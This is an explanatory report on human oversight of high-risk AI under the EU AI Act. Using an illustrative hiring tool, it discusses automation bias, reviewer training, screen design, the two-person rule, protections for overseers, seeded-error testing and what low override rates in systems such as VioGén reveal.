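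For the hiring tool, these results favour practice on real files over a lecture. The employer could use 40 old applications for which experienced recruiters have agreed on the right answer, including 12 that the tool got wrong. The 12 should include both wrongful rejections of people with foreign certificates and unqualified applicants whom the tool passed without a flag. The reviewer would decide each case and immediately learn the right answer. Medical educators tried a similar combination in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), where students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then worked through a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot.

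A good score on such an exercise can be misleading. If the reviewer catches 7 of the 12 errors and wrongly changes 2 of the 28 correct recommendations, the number of wrong decisions falls from 12 to 7. But errors are three times as common in the practice files as in real ones. At the same rates of catches and wrong changes, the illustrative month of 1,000 applications would end with about 106 wrong decisions, compared with 100 without review. One more catch in the practice session would have lowered that estimate to about 98, so a 40-file exercise can be used for teaching but is too small to measure a reviewer's performance.

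### Warnings about errors and responsibility

A warning costs much less than a course. *Check the box!*, the study of AI-based personnel selection mentioned earlier, tested warnings on a task very similar to the hiring tool's. Participants chose applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some received general information, some also learned that the system could make errors, and some were told that they were responsible for the decision.

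Participants who knew about possible errors checked the system's output more thoroughly, but to the researchers' surprise, those who had been told about their responsibility did not. More thorough checking was correlated with better choices of applicants, but may not have caused them.

An older result seems to contradict this. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), found less automation bias among students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The results may differ because being answerable to somebody is different from reading a sentence about responsibility. If so, an employer would gain little by having its reviewer sign a statement that "the final decision is mine", and more by regularly asking the reviewer to explain a few decisions.

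Vicente and Matute's experiment and the knee-scan study showed that warnings have clear limits. Reviewers can't tell from a general warning which recommendations are wrong, so those who take it seriously may override more recommendations, including correct ones.

A warning about the particular case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, published in June 2026, reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of six cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from the judgements of three different language models.

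The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had AI training, so the trial shows that changing the screen can improve the performance of people who are already trained. It does not show which of the two cues helped. A traffic light like this is also an AI output, and it can fail in the same way as the first. If all three models misread foreign certificates, the reviewer will see a green light next to a wrongful rejection. The software company would have to test the light on the applications that its tool gets wrong.

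### Whether literacy makes people overconfident

People who know more about AI may also be overconfident when they use it. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes et al., 2026), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. Participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people produced similar results.

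This does not show that training causes overconfidence, because the researchers compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, and confident people may be more likely to learn about it. The Act's definition of literacy also includes awareness of risks and possible harm, as well as technical knowledge. A course on how language models work might have a different effect from an afternoon spent on the hiring tool's mistakes.

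The result is still a reason not to judge a programme by a feedback form. Reviewers who feel well prepared after a course may have become better at finding errors, or only more certain that they would. The trainer can easily check this in the practice session by asking reviewers, before revealing the answers, how many of the tool's errors they think they found. A reviewer who guesses 11 but found 7 of the 12 needs more practice, and should hear about the 5 they missed before going back to real applications.

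## Assigning and equipping the people who oversee

Besides training, an effective reviewer needs a system that people can overrule, permission to overrule it, and enough time to judge when to do so. Article 14 of the AI Act makes the software company responsible for building a system that people can overrule. Article 26(2) makes the employer responsible for much of the rest, because it requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

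### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists five things an overseer must be able to do. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to do each of them, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act does not break down the deployer's oversight duties in the same way, so the last column below applies Article 26(2) to the hiring tool.

| Ability | What the software company supplies | What the employer adds |
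|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the tool's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Known errors, accuracy for different groups, and a view of trends such as a jump in rejections | A reviewer who knows the trade and its certificates, and time to look at the trends |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Instructions and screens that show where people tend to over-rely on the tool | Practice on the tool's real mistakes, and a manageable workload |
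| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The grounds for each recommendation and the meaning of any score | Training on this tool, and access to the whole application |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the tool | An override control as quick to use as the accept control | Authority to use it without asking a manager |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the tool | A stop button or similar procedure that leaves the system in a safe state | Someone who may stop it, and a way to handle applications without it |

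Monitoring requires looking for patterns across files as well as reading them individually. A monthly count of rejections by certificate type would immediately reveal a pattern that a reviewer would have no reason to suspect from a single rejected welder.

Interpretation can fail for reasons outside the employer's control. Punzi and colleagues warn that when a hiring tool runs on another company's language model, the deployer may struggle to oversee it meaningfully because technical information is missing. If the software company doesn't know why the model gave a low score, the employer cannot fix that by training its reviewer.

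The word "reverse" in point (d) implies that an overseer can undo an output after it has taken effect. For the hiring tool, this means reopening an application after the rejection letter has gone out, which is possible only while the job is vacant.

Sometimes an employer must stop using the tool, which affects every application. Under Article 26(5), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority. An employer that has let its other recruiters go since buying the tool may find it very hard to suspend it.

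For practical measures, a provider can consult AESIA's *Human oversight guideline*, which the Spanish authority based on the June 2024 text of the Act.

The four qualities in Article 26(2) leave out part of what makes an overseer effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses an account by Sterz and colleagues in which an effective overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (which an exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. Authority roughly matches the means to intervene, and competence and training match the knowledge. The other two have no obvious counterpart in the article unless "support" covers them.

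### Who has to deal with automation bias

Automation bias occurs in the employer's office, but the duty to make overseers aware of it appears only in Article 14, which binds the software company. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute this to European product-safety law, which focuses on the product's supplier.

They argue that the division does not fit what psychologists know about the causes, which include tiredness, conscientiousness, accountability, training, screen design, workload, task difficulty and the social environment. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the employer controls most of the rest. A warning from the provider will have little effect if the employer rewards its reviewer for the number of files closed or wants the shortlist by noon.

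Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the Act as binding deployers too. Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias, but it requires deployers to give overseers the "necessary" training and support. What is necessary depends on what Article 14 expects overseers to be able to do, which includes staying aware of the bias. On this reading, the employer must help its reviewer stay aware of the bias to the extent that the employer controls its causes. They claim only that this interpretation is possible and, in their view, plausible.

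A provider might also read its duty much more narrowly and argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough, because point (b) concerns enabling people "to remain aware" of a tendency, not reducing it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will take this view. They reject it because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that requirement would mean nothing if nobody assessed whether the awareness measures worked.

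The narrow reading seems weak for providers, since point (b) only spells out part of the general duty in Article 14(1). The employer's position is less clear. Its best argument is that Article 26(3) preserves its freedom to organise its own resources, but the article grants that freedom "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures". The employer can therefore choose how to carry out the measures but can't organise its resources in a way that defeats them. An employer that gives its reviewer almost no time could also breach the duty of "necessary support", even if it has no separate duty about automation bias. No court has decided these questions.

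A duty aimed only at over-reliance could also do harm. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers may design systems that encourage people to override too much, for example by attaching a note of doubt to the output. This would harm the deployer and the people affected. The hiring tool makes nine correct recommendations for every wrong one, so someone who overrides it too readily could reject many correct ones.

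### The staffing sum

If a proper review of an application takes 10 minutes, reviewing the hiring tool's 1,000 monthly applications would take about 167 hours, which is roughly one full-time job. If the employer sets aside only 20 hours a month, the reviewer has 1.2 minutes per application. That is enough time to read the recommendation and skim a CV, but hardly enough to work out what a foreign welding certificate covers.

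In four workshops, Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they used what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for undeserved points, or focused on borderline cases. The workshops were a design exercise with small groups, so they are better evidence of how people experience such work than of how many errors they catch.

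The employer could follow the same approach. Twenty hours is enough to review 120 applications at 10 minutes each, which could be the 80 with foreign certificates and 40 others. As calculated earlier, concentrating on the 80 is a good way to reduce wrong decisions. But the remaining 880 applicants would get a decision without any human involvement, so Article 22 of the GDPR would probably apply to those the tool rejects, and the employer would need one of the article's exceptions.

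If the reviewer spends 10 minutes on each of the 80 difficult files, the remaining time allows about 26 seconds for each of the other 920, which a regulator is unlikely to accept as a real review. Reviewing only the rejections, at 10 minutes each, would still take about 127 hours a month. This assumes that 300 of the 1,000 applicants are qualified and that the tool wrongly rejects 80 of them and wrongly invites 20 others, which results in 760 rejections.

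The Act sets no minimum time per case, but the instructions for use might, and Article 26(1) requires the employer to follow them. A buyer should therefore ask how long reviewers had per file when the software company tested its oversight measures. If they had 10 minutes and the buyer's reviewer will have one, the test results are weak evidence of how well the measures will work for the buyer.

In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. The essay, which contains no new data, adds that hospitals adopt AI partly because specialists are scarce, but that specialists who leave routine work to it may over time lose the skill to notice its mistakes. An employer could counter this by having its reviewer decide some applications each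 month without the tool.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A tool can withhold its recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans in AI-Assisted* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have the same purpose.

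Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, ask for it, or wait for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got a suggestion with an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so an employer that judges a screen by staff satisfaction may well choose one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

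Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. For the hiring tool, the same effect would raise both the catch rate and the false override rate. This step did not slow the radiologists down, but they presumably had to examine each X-ray either way. A reviewer who now only skims the files would need much more time to decide first.

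Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric judgements of the risk of violence. Three such designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, and an employer cannot assume that its reviewer enjoys it.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw the AI's answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted its answer 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones, but not very well. The researchers did not find the same pattern when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

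People who rejected a wrong suggestion still got only 28.9 per cent of the questions right, because people can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. If a yes-or-no recommendation is wrong, the correct answer is the other option. Correcting a ranking of 50 applicants is harder, because a reviewer who knows the ranking is wrong still has to work out the right order.

Dividing the decision into specific checks may help more generally. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the separate requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant does not respond. Participants with AI help relied on some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from good advice than they lost from bad advice. The study compared them with people working without AI, so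 it does not isolate the effect of dividing up the task. The hiring tool could still show questions with answers in the file, such as "Is the licence valid?" and "Does this certificate cover pipe welding?", before it shows an overall "yes" or "no".

### Explanations, confidence displays and pauses

The evidence that explanations help people oversee AI is mixed, though software companies often present them as the main aid to oversight. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If an AI wrongly recommends rejecting a welder's job application, for example, a fluent explanation can make the overseer more likely to agree.

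Explanations do help under some conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. The hiring tool's explanation "weak match with job profile" doesn't meet this condition, because the reviewer has to assess the whole application to check it. If the tool instead says "No valid welding certificate found" and links to the scanned certificate, the reviewer can quickly open the scan and see a certificate that the tool couldn't read.

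Even a good explanation covers only what the tool detected. If the tool does not detect an expired licence, its explanation for a "yes" will not mention the licence.

A confidence display shows the system's estimate of how likely each output is to be correct. It is useful only if the system is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70 per cent of outputs with a confidence of 70 per cent are correct. Gitau notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. A badly calibrated display could lead the reviewer to check the wrong files.

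Good calibration may not be enough either. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust to the AI's reliability, but that this alone did not improve their decisions. Their explanation was that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. The two medical trials with such cues described earlier also had mixed results. Clinicians reading knee scans still made more mistakes at low confidence, while AI-trained physicians did better when shown a traffic light and an accuracy figure.

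It may be better to use confidence to decide how people review a case. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the model was wrong on 76 of the 122 low-confidence questions. The hiring tool could withhold its recommendation on low-confidence files until the reviewer has decided, and show it immediately on the rest. This would not catch the tool's confident mistakes, so the software company should check how many of the 40 errors on foreign certificates were made with high confidence.

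There is less evidence on forced pauses. Buçinca and colleagues tested a delay before the suggestion appeared, but their main comparison combined it with the other two designs, so the result does not show what a pause achieves by itself. Pauses are also harder to justify when time is short. A 30-second pause on each of 1,000 applications adds up to more than eight hours a month, about two-fifths of a 20-hour budget, and the reviewer may spend that time looking at something else. Withholding the recommendation while the reviewer reads the application uses the same time for the review itself.

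### The two-person rule for biometric identification

The Act requires a second reviewer for only one kind of high-risk system: remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

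Under Recital 73, reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, the two people may work for the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. An automatic record of their separate checks in the system's logs can be enough. Article 12(3) requires the system to be able to record who the two people were.

The two-person rule has a broad exception for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which applies where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, and the authorities in them are probably among the main users of the technology. Anyone assessing such a system has to check national law before assuming that two people looked at a match.

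Because both people must confirm a match, either one can block it. If they work independently, a wrong match gets through only when both miss it. With a catch rate *d* and a false override rate *f* for each reviewer, the pair's rates are:

catch rate = 1 − (1 − *d*)²

false override rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)²

For the illustrative reviewer with *d* = 40 per cent and *f* = 5 per cent, the catch rate rises to 64 per cent and the false override rate to 9.75 per cent. The table applies these rates to 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and also shows the results when both reviewers must agree to an override.

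| Arrangement | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrong outputs that remain | Correct outputs overturned | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One reviewer | 40% | 5% | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Two reviewers, either can block | 64% | 9.75% | 36 | about 88 | about 124 |
| Two reviewers, both needed to override | 16% | 0.25% | 84 | about 2 | about 86 |

The Act's rule looks like the worst arrangement when judged by total errors. Letting either reviewer block a match always lowers the ratio of catches to false overrides, as long as each reviewer is better than chance, and here the ratio falls from 8 to about 6.6.

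But the two kinds of error have different consequences. If reviewers miss a wrong match, guards may stop an innocent person. If they block a correct one, the system's user doesn't act on it, but may get another chance. Adding a second reviewer prevents 24 more wrongful actions and blocks about 43 more correct matches, which is worthwhile if acting wrongly is at least 1.8 times as bad as wrongly failing to act. Most people would probably agree that detaining an innocent person is that much worse, but perhaps not if the correct match would have stopped an attack.

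If the employer mainly wants to avoid rejecting qualified people, it can let either of two reviewers turn a "no" into an interview. If it wants the fewest mistakes overall, it should require both reviewers to agree before they change a decision. Either rule doubles the staffing, so two people spending 10 minutes each on every application would need about 333 hours a month.

These figures all assume that the two reviewers judge independently, which is hard to achieve in practice. Two colleagues with the same training may both distrust the same kind of certificate. The second reviewer may look less carefully knowing that the first has confirmed a match, and the first may rely on the second to catch any mistake. If the second reviewer catches only 10 per cent of the errors the first missed, the pair's catch rate is 46 per cent instead of 64. The overlap would also reduce false overrides, so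 the employer would be paying two people for little more than the work of one.

Face recognition matches are also hard for people to check. The software searches for the most similar face, so its wrong matches tend to be people who really do look alike. If one person accepts a wrong match, another is likely to accept it too.

The flight simulation study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, mentioned earlier on training, also compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. These crews worked together, whereas Article 14(5) requires separate checks, so the result is mainly a warning about seating two people at one screen. An organisation can keep the checks independent by hiding each person's verdict from the other and choosing people with different backgrounds.

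### Protecting people who overrule the system

A reviewer with formal authority to overrule a hiring tool may still have good reasons not to. If the reviewer approves a wrongful rejection, the mistake will probably never be discovered. But if the reviewer overrules the tool and the candidate turns out to be unqualified, a manager wastes an hour on the interview and knows whom to blame. Reviewers who care about keeping their jobs will learn to approve rejections, even if the employer never asks them to.

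The AI Act has no specific protection against that pressure. The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, does. It covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing services, and that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. In the text published on EUR-Lex, Article 10(2) goes further than Article 26(2) of the AI Act in three ways:

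- The platform must provide sufficient staff for effective oversight and evaluation of the impact of individual decisions.
- The overseers' authority must expressly include overriding automated decisions.
- Overseers must have protection from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment when they exercise their functions.

A human must also make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Workers can ask for a review of important decisions, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If a breach of these rules concerns data protection, authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

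The staffing rule is the most relevant to the sums above. "Sufficient" is vague, but it lets an authority ask directly whether 20 hours a month is enough. Under the AI Act, the authority would have to base that question on the term "necessary support". The protection from dismissal is fairly practical but limited. It covers people who exercise their oversight function, so it presumably would not protect a reviewer who approved everything unread. An employer could also pass over an inconvenient reviewer for promotion and give another reason.

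Most of this is not yet in force. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). By the day before the deadline, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws, while eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so in most of the EU an overseer at a platform must still rely on existing employment law.

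The directive would not cover the employer in the running example, which is not a platform, but the employer could adopt similar rules, perhaps in an agreement with its works council. It could promise in writing that the reviewer needs no approval to override the tool, that it will not set a target for agreement with the tool, and that a mistaken override will not count against the reviewer if the file shows a reason for it. It could also have someone reread a random sample of the rejections that the reviewer approved. Wrongful rejections would then be as visible as wasted interviews, and approving a rejection would no longer be safer for the reviewer than overriding it.

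## Testing whether oversight works

An employer that has trained its reviewer, given them authority and promised not to punish overrides will have many documents to prove it, but they would look the same if the reviewer approved every recommendation unread. A written procedure records what should happen, a certificate shows that someone took a course, and a signature shows that someone completed the form. In the illustrative month of 1,000 applications, a reviewer who misses 60 of the hiring tool's 100 errors still signs all 1,000 decisions.

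Measuring the catch rate requires someone other than the reviewer to know which recommendations are wrong. One way to do this is to place known errors, called seeded errors, among the real cases and count how many the reviewer corrects.

### How airports test their screeners

Many airports already do this with baggage screeners. Software called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into that of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. The software added an item to 2.9 per cent of bags. Screeners knew they were being tested, but not on which bags.

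The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the projected items were more likely to find the real ones. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower share than for the projected ones. Earlier research had found that about a third of projected images looked unrealistic. Seeded tests are therefore better for comparing reviewers, or tracking one reviewer over time, than for measuring an exact catch rate. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate the catch rate.

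Buser and colleagues also calculated how many test items are needed to compare screeners fairly. With about 100 items per screener, roughly 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 80 per cent if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that level took 214 items on average. An employer that disciplines its reviewer for a low score in a month with 10 seeded errors would mostly be punishing bad luck.

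EU law regulates these tests. Under the European Commission's *EC Regulation 2015/1998* (2015), in its original wording, the software may not warn screeners that an image is coming, must reveal it afterwards, and must be able to store each person's results for at least 12 months. National authorities must check that the images are realistic. X-ray equipment operators must be recertified at least every three years, which includes an evaluation of their performance on the job. The AI Act has no comparable rules for people who oversee high-risk systems.

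### A test for the hiring tool

The employer could set up a similar test in five steps:

1. Collect old applications on which several experienced recruiters, working without the tool, agree about the right answer.
2. Each month, add 10 of them with a wrong recommendation and 10 with a correct one to the reviewer's queue. The wrong ones should resemble the tool's real errors, so about 4 of the 10 should involve foreign certificates.
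3. Record how many wrong recommendations the reviewer corrects and how many correct ones the reviewer changes.
4. Remove the test files before they can affect a shortlist, and tell the reviewer which files they were and what the right answers were.
5. Start a new count whenever the tool, the screen, the workload or the reviewer changes.

Because some test files are correct, the reviewer can't learn to expect an error in every one. The feedback in step 4 may also improve the reviewer's work. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) reports an experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter in which feedback on past decisions improved people's performance. Explaining the algorithm helped more people notice its bias but did not improve their decisions on average.

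The employer should decide before the test how it will respond to each result, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterwards. It might decide, for example, to stop showing recommendations for foreign certificates if the reviewer catches fewer than half of the seeded errors in those files.

### How many seeded errors it takes

For an expected catch rate *d* and a margin of error *E*, the number of seeded errors needed at 95 per cent confidence is approximately:

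*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *E*²

The table uses a catch rate of 40 per cent. Thirty seeded errors among 1,000 files is close to the airport's rate.

| Margin of error | Seeded errors needed | Time at 10 a month | Time at 30 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 | Over 2 months | Under 1 month |
| 10 points | 93 | Over 9 months | Over 3 months |
| 5 points | 369 | Over 3 years | Over 1 year |

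Halving the margin of error takes four times as many seeded errors. Measuring the effect of a change is also slow, because it takes two measurements. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 60 per cent in the share of errors caught, the employer needs about 95 seeded errors before the change and 95 after it. For a rise from 40 to 50 per cent, it needs about 385 each time.

The false override rate is much easier to measure because every false override is among the reviewer's own changes. The reviewer in the running example makes 85 changes a month. If an experienced colleague rechecks all 85 and finds that 45 were wrong, the employer knows the false override rate to within about 1.4 points after one month. The 10 correct test files alone are far too few to give that precision.

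It makes sense to measure the false override rate first, since it determines how precisely the employer needs to know the catch rate. At the tool's error rate of 10 per cent, review reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than nine times the false override rate. With a false override rate of 5 per cent, the catch rate has to exceed 45 per cent, so an estimate of 40 per cent, give or take 10 percentage points, is too imprecise to show whether review reduces errors. With a false override rate of 1 per cent, the catch rate only has to exceed 9 per cent, and the same estimate is enough to show that it does.

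Seeding errors can also change the detection rate it is meant to measure. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a reviewer who sees more errors may become more alert. Adding 10 errors to the hiring tool's 100 should make little difference. But if a tool makes only 10 errors a month, adding 30 would quadruple the number the reviewer sees, and the measured rate would probably be higher than the rate in a month without seeding.

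### Testing without harming anyone

The most realistic way for an employer to test oversight would be to change the tool's recommendation for a real applicant and see whether the reviewer notices. This is also the hardest test to justify, because a qualified person could lose an interview if the reviewer misses the error and nobody reverses it. The employer would need software that holds back every test decision, and even then the applicant might wait longer for an answer. In a hospital or a police force, an uncorrected error could kill someone.

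Replaying old applications avoids most of this danger, but the employer needs a legal basis for keeping and reusing the files, and should remove names or use invented applications instead. The employer also has to keep the reviewer from recognising repeated applications. The aviation rules limit repetition of some test images to once in 12 months, which seems a reasonable minimum interval here too. Because the test measures the reviewer as well as the tool, the employer should tell reviewers that they will be tested and, where national law requires it, agree the arrangements with the works council.

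Testing reviewers on old cases in a training room is safer still, but reviewers who know they are taking a test may try harder than usual.

Two methods need no planted errors. The first uses a fault that someone has already found. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare tool in the United States that had shown staff some wrong scores because of a technical fault. They compared those scores with what the tool should have shown, and found that staff had overruled many of the wrong ones. If the software company fixes 30 of the hiring tool's 40 monthly errors on foreign certificates, the employer can run the last three months of applications through the new version. It will then have about 90 known errors and a record of how the reviewer dealt with each, almost as many as nine months of seeding would provide. The result applies only to that kind of error.

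The second method is to recheck a random sample of the reviewer's approvals. In the running example, the reviewer approves 915 recommendations a month, 60 of them wrong. Suppose an experienced recruiter rereads 200 of the 915 files, without seeing what the tool or the reviewer decided, and finds 13 errors. Combined with the 40 errors the reviewer is known to have caught, this gives a catch rate between about 31 and 55 per cent. The estimate is roughly as precise as one from a test with 93 seeded errors, and it takes one month. At 10 minutes a file, the recruiter needs 33 hours for the sample and 14 for rechecking the overrides. If the recruiter finds applicants who were wrongly rejected, the employer can still invite them.

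### Reading the override rate

Most organisations have never run such a test, and many can say only how often their staff overrule the system. In each of these illustrative months of 1,000 recommendations, the override rate is 2 per cent:

| Tool and reviewer | Errors by the tool | Overrides | Errors caught | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, excellent reviewer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
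| Less accurate tool, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Less accurate tool, reviewer who overrides at random | 100 | 20 | 2 | 116 |

The number of errors reviewers catch cannot exceed the number of outputs they change. The share of errors they catch can therefore be no higher than the override rate (the share of outputs they change) divided by the tool's error rate. If a tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and staff change 2 per cent of its outputs, they catch at most a fifth of the errors.

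Public agencies have reported some very low override rates. In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again, and the woman's protection depends partly on the score. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, reports that officers left the score unchanged 95 per cent of the time, citing a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure ten years after that work, according to The Star's reprint of the newspaper's investigation, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure describes an earlier version of the system, which Spain has since overhauled, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

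Eticas concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and delegate their judgement to it. That may be right, but neither the 95 per cent figure nor the deaths prove it. A judicial review of 98 killings found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women as at negligible or low risk. About 85 per cent of the women in active cases in November 2024 had these ratings, so if the periods are comparable, women with low scores accounted for a smaller share of the killings than of the cases. The scores probably contained some information about risk, although women with higher scores also got more protection. The figures do not show how many of the 55 scores an attentive officer would have raised with the evidence available then.

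In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. A prison official cited in *RisCanvi* (Pascual, 2021) said staff changed the score in only 1 per cent of cases. In a 2014 evaluation, the system had rated only 57 per cent of the people who did not reoffend as low risk. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who studied the algorithm, put its AUC at 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. He also found that people given the same 43 pieces of information did about as well as the algorithm. Staff with no other information would have had little reason to change the score, and more overrides might only have produced different mistakes.

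Overrides were even rarer in Poland. From 2014 to 2019, job centres there used a questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to government data publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, attributes the pattern in the two Spanish systems to automation bias and fear of blame. An official who departs from the score must justify the decision in writing and answers personally for a bad outcome, while one who follows it can blame the protocol. This account of the incentives is plausible, but he did not measure how often officials catch the systems' errors, so his conclusion that human oversight is ineffective in practice goes further than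 his evidence.

An employer can learn more by tracking its override rate over time. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question VioGén less when they have more work. If the hiring tool's reviewer makes half as many changes during a hiring rush, and the applications are similar, the cause is more likely to be rushed review than a better tool.

Time per case works best as a warning that a review was too short. A reviewer who closes a file after 15 seconds can't have compared a foreign certificate with the job requirements, but one who takes 10 minutes may have been on the phone. A log of the documents the reviewer opened is more useful.

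Agreement between reviewers can be just as misleading. Two people who each override 5 per cent of recommendations at random will agree on 90.5 per cent of applications, and two who approve everything will always agree. Disagreements between reviewers are more informative because they point to applications with no obvious answer. The employer should not use those applications as seeded errors.

### Why automation bias is hard to prove

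A low catch rate can mean either that the reviewer trusts the tool too much or that they know too little about the subject. The trial of AI-trained physicians left the same uncertainty. To separate the two explanations, the employer has to give the same files to comparable reviewers without the tool's recommendations. If they identify 70 per cent of the wrongly rejected welders and the reviewer who sees the recommendations identifies only 40 per cent, automation bias is a good explanation for the difference.

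A legal dispute usually concerns only one or a few decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely show that automation bias affected the outcome, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many observations. Even a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors misses one in ten, so a rejected applicant cannot tell from one letter whether the reviewer was careful or biased. Re-enacting the process as an experiment would probably be too slow and expensive. Standardised tests might one day lower the cost, but psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the instructions given to reviewers and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

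People may disagree about what counts as an error of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider states that its hiring tool will select every group at a rate at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. The tool then selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's and the tool fails the provider's own test. But Langer and colleagues found that people who see such numbers may still judge the process fair. The law does not settle the question either, because EU courts have relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition to identify discrimination.

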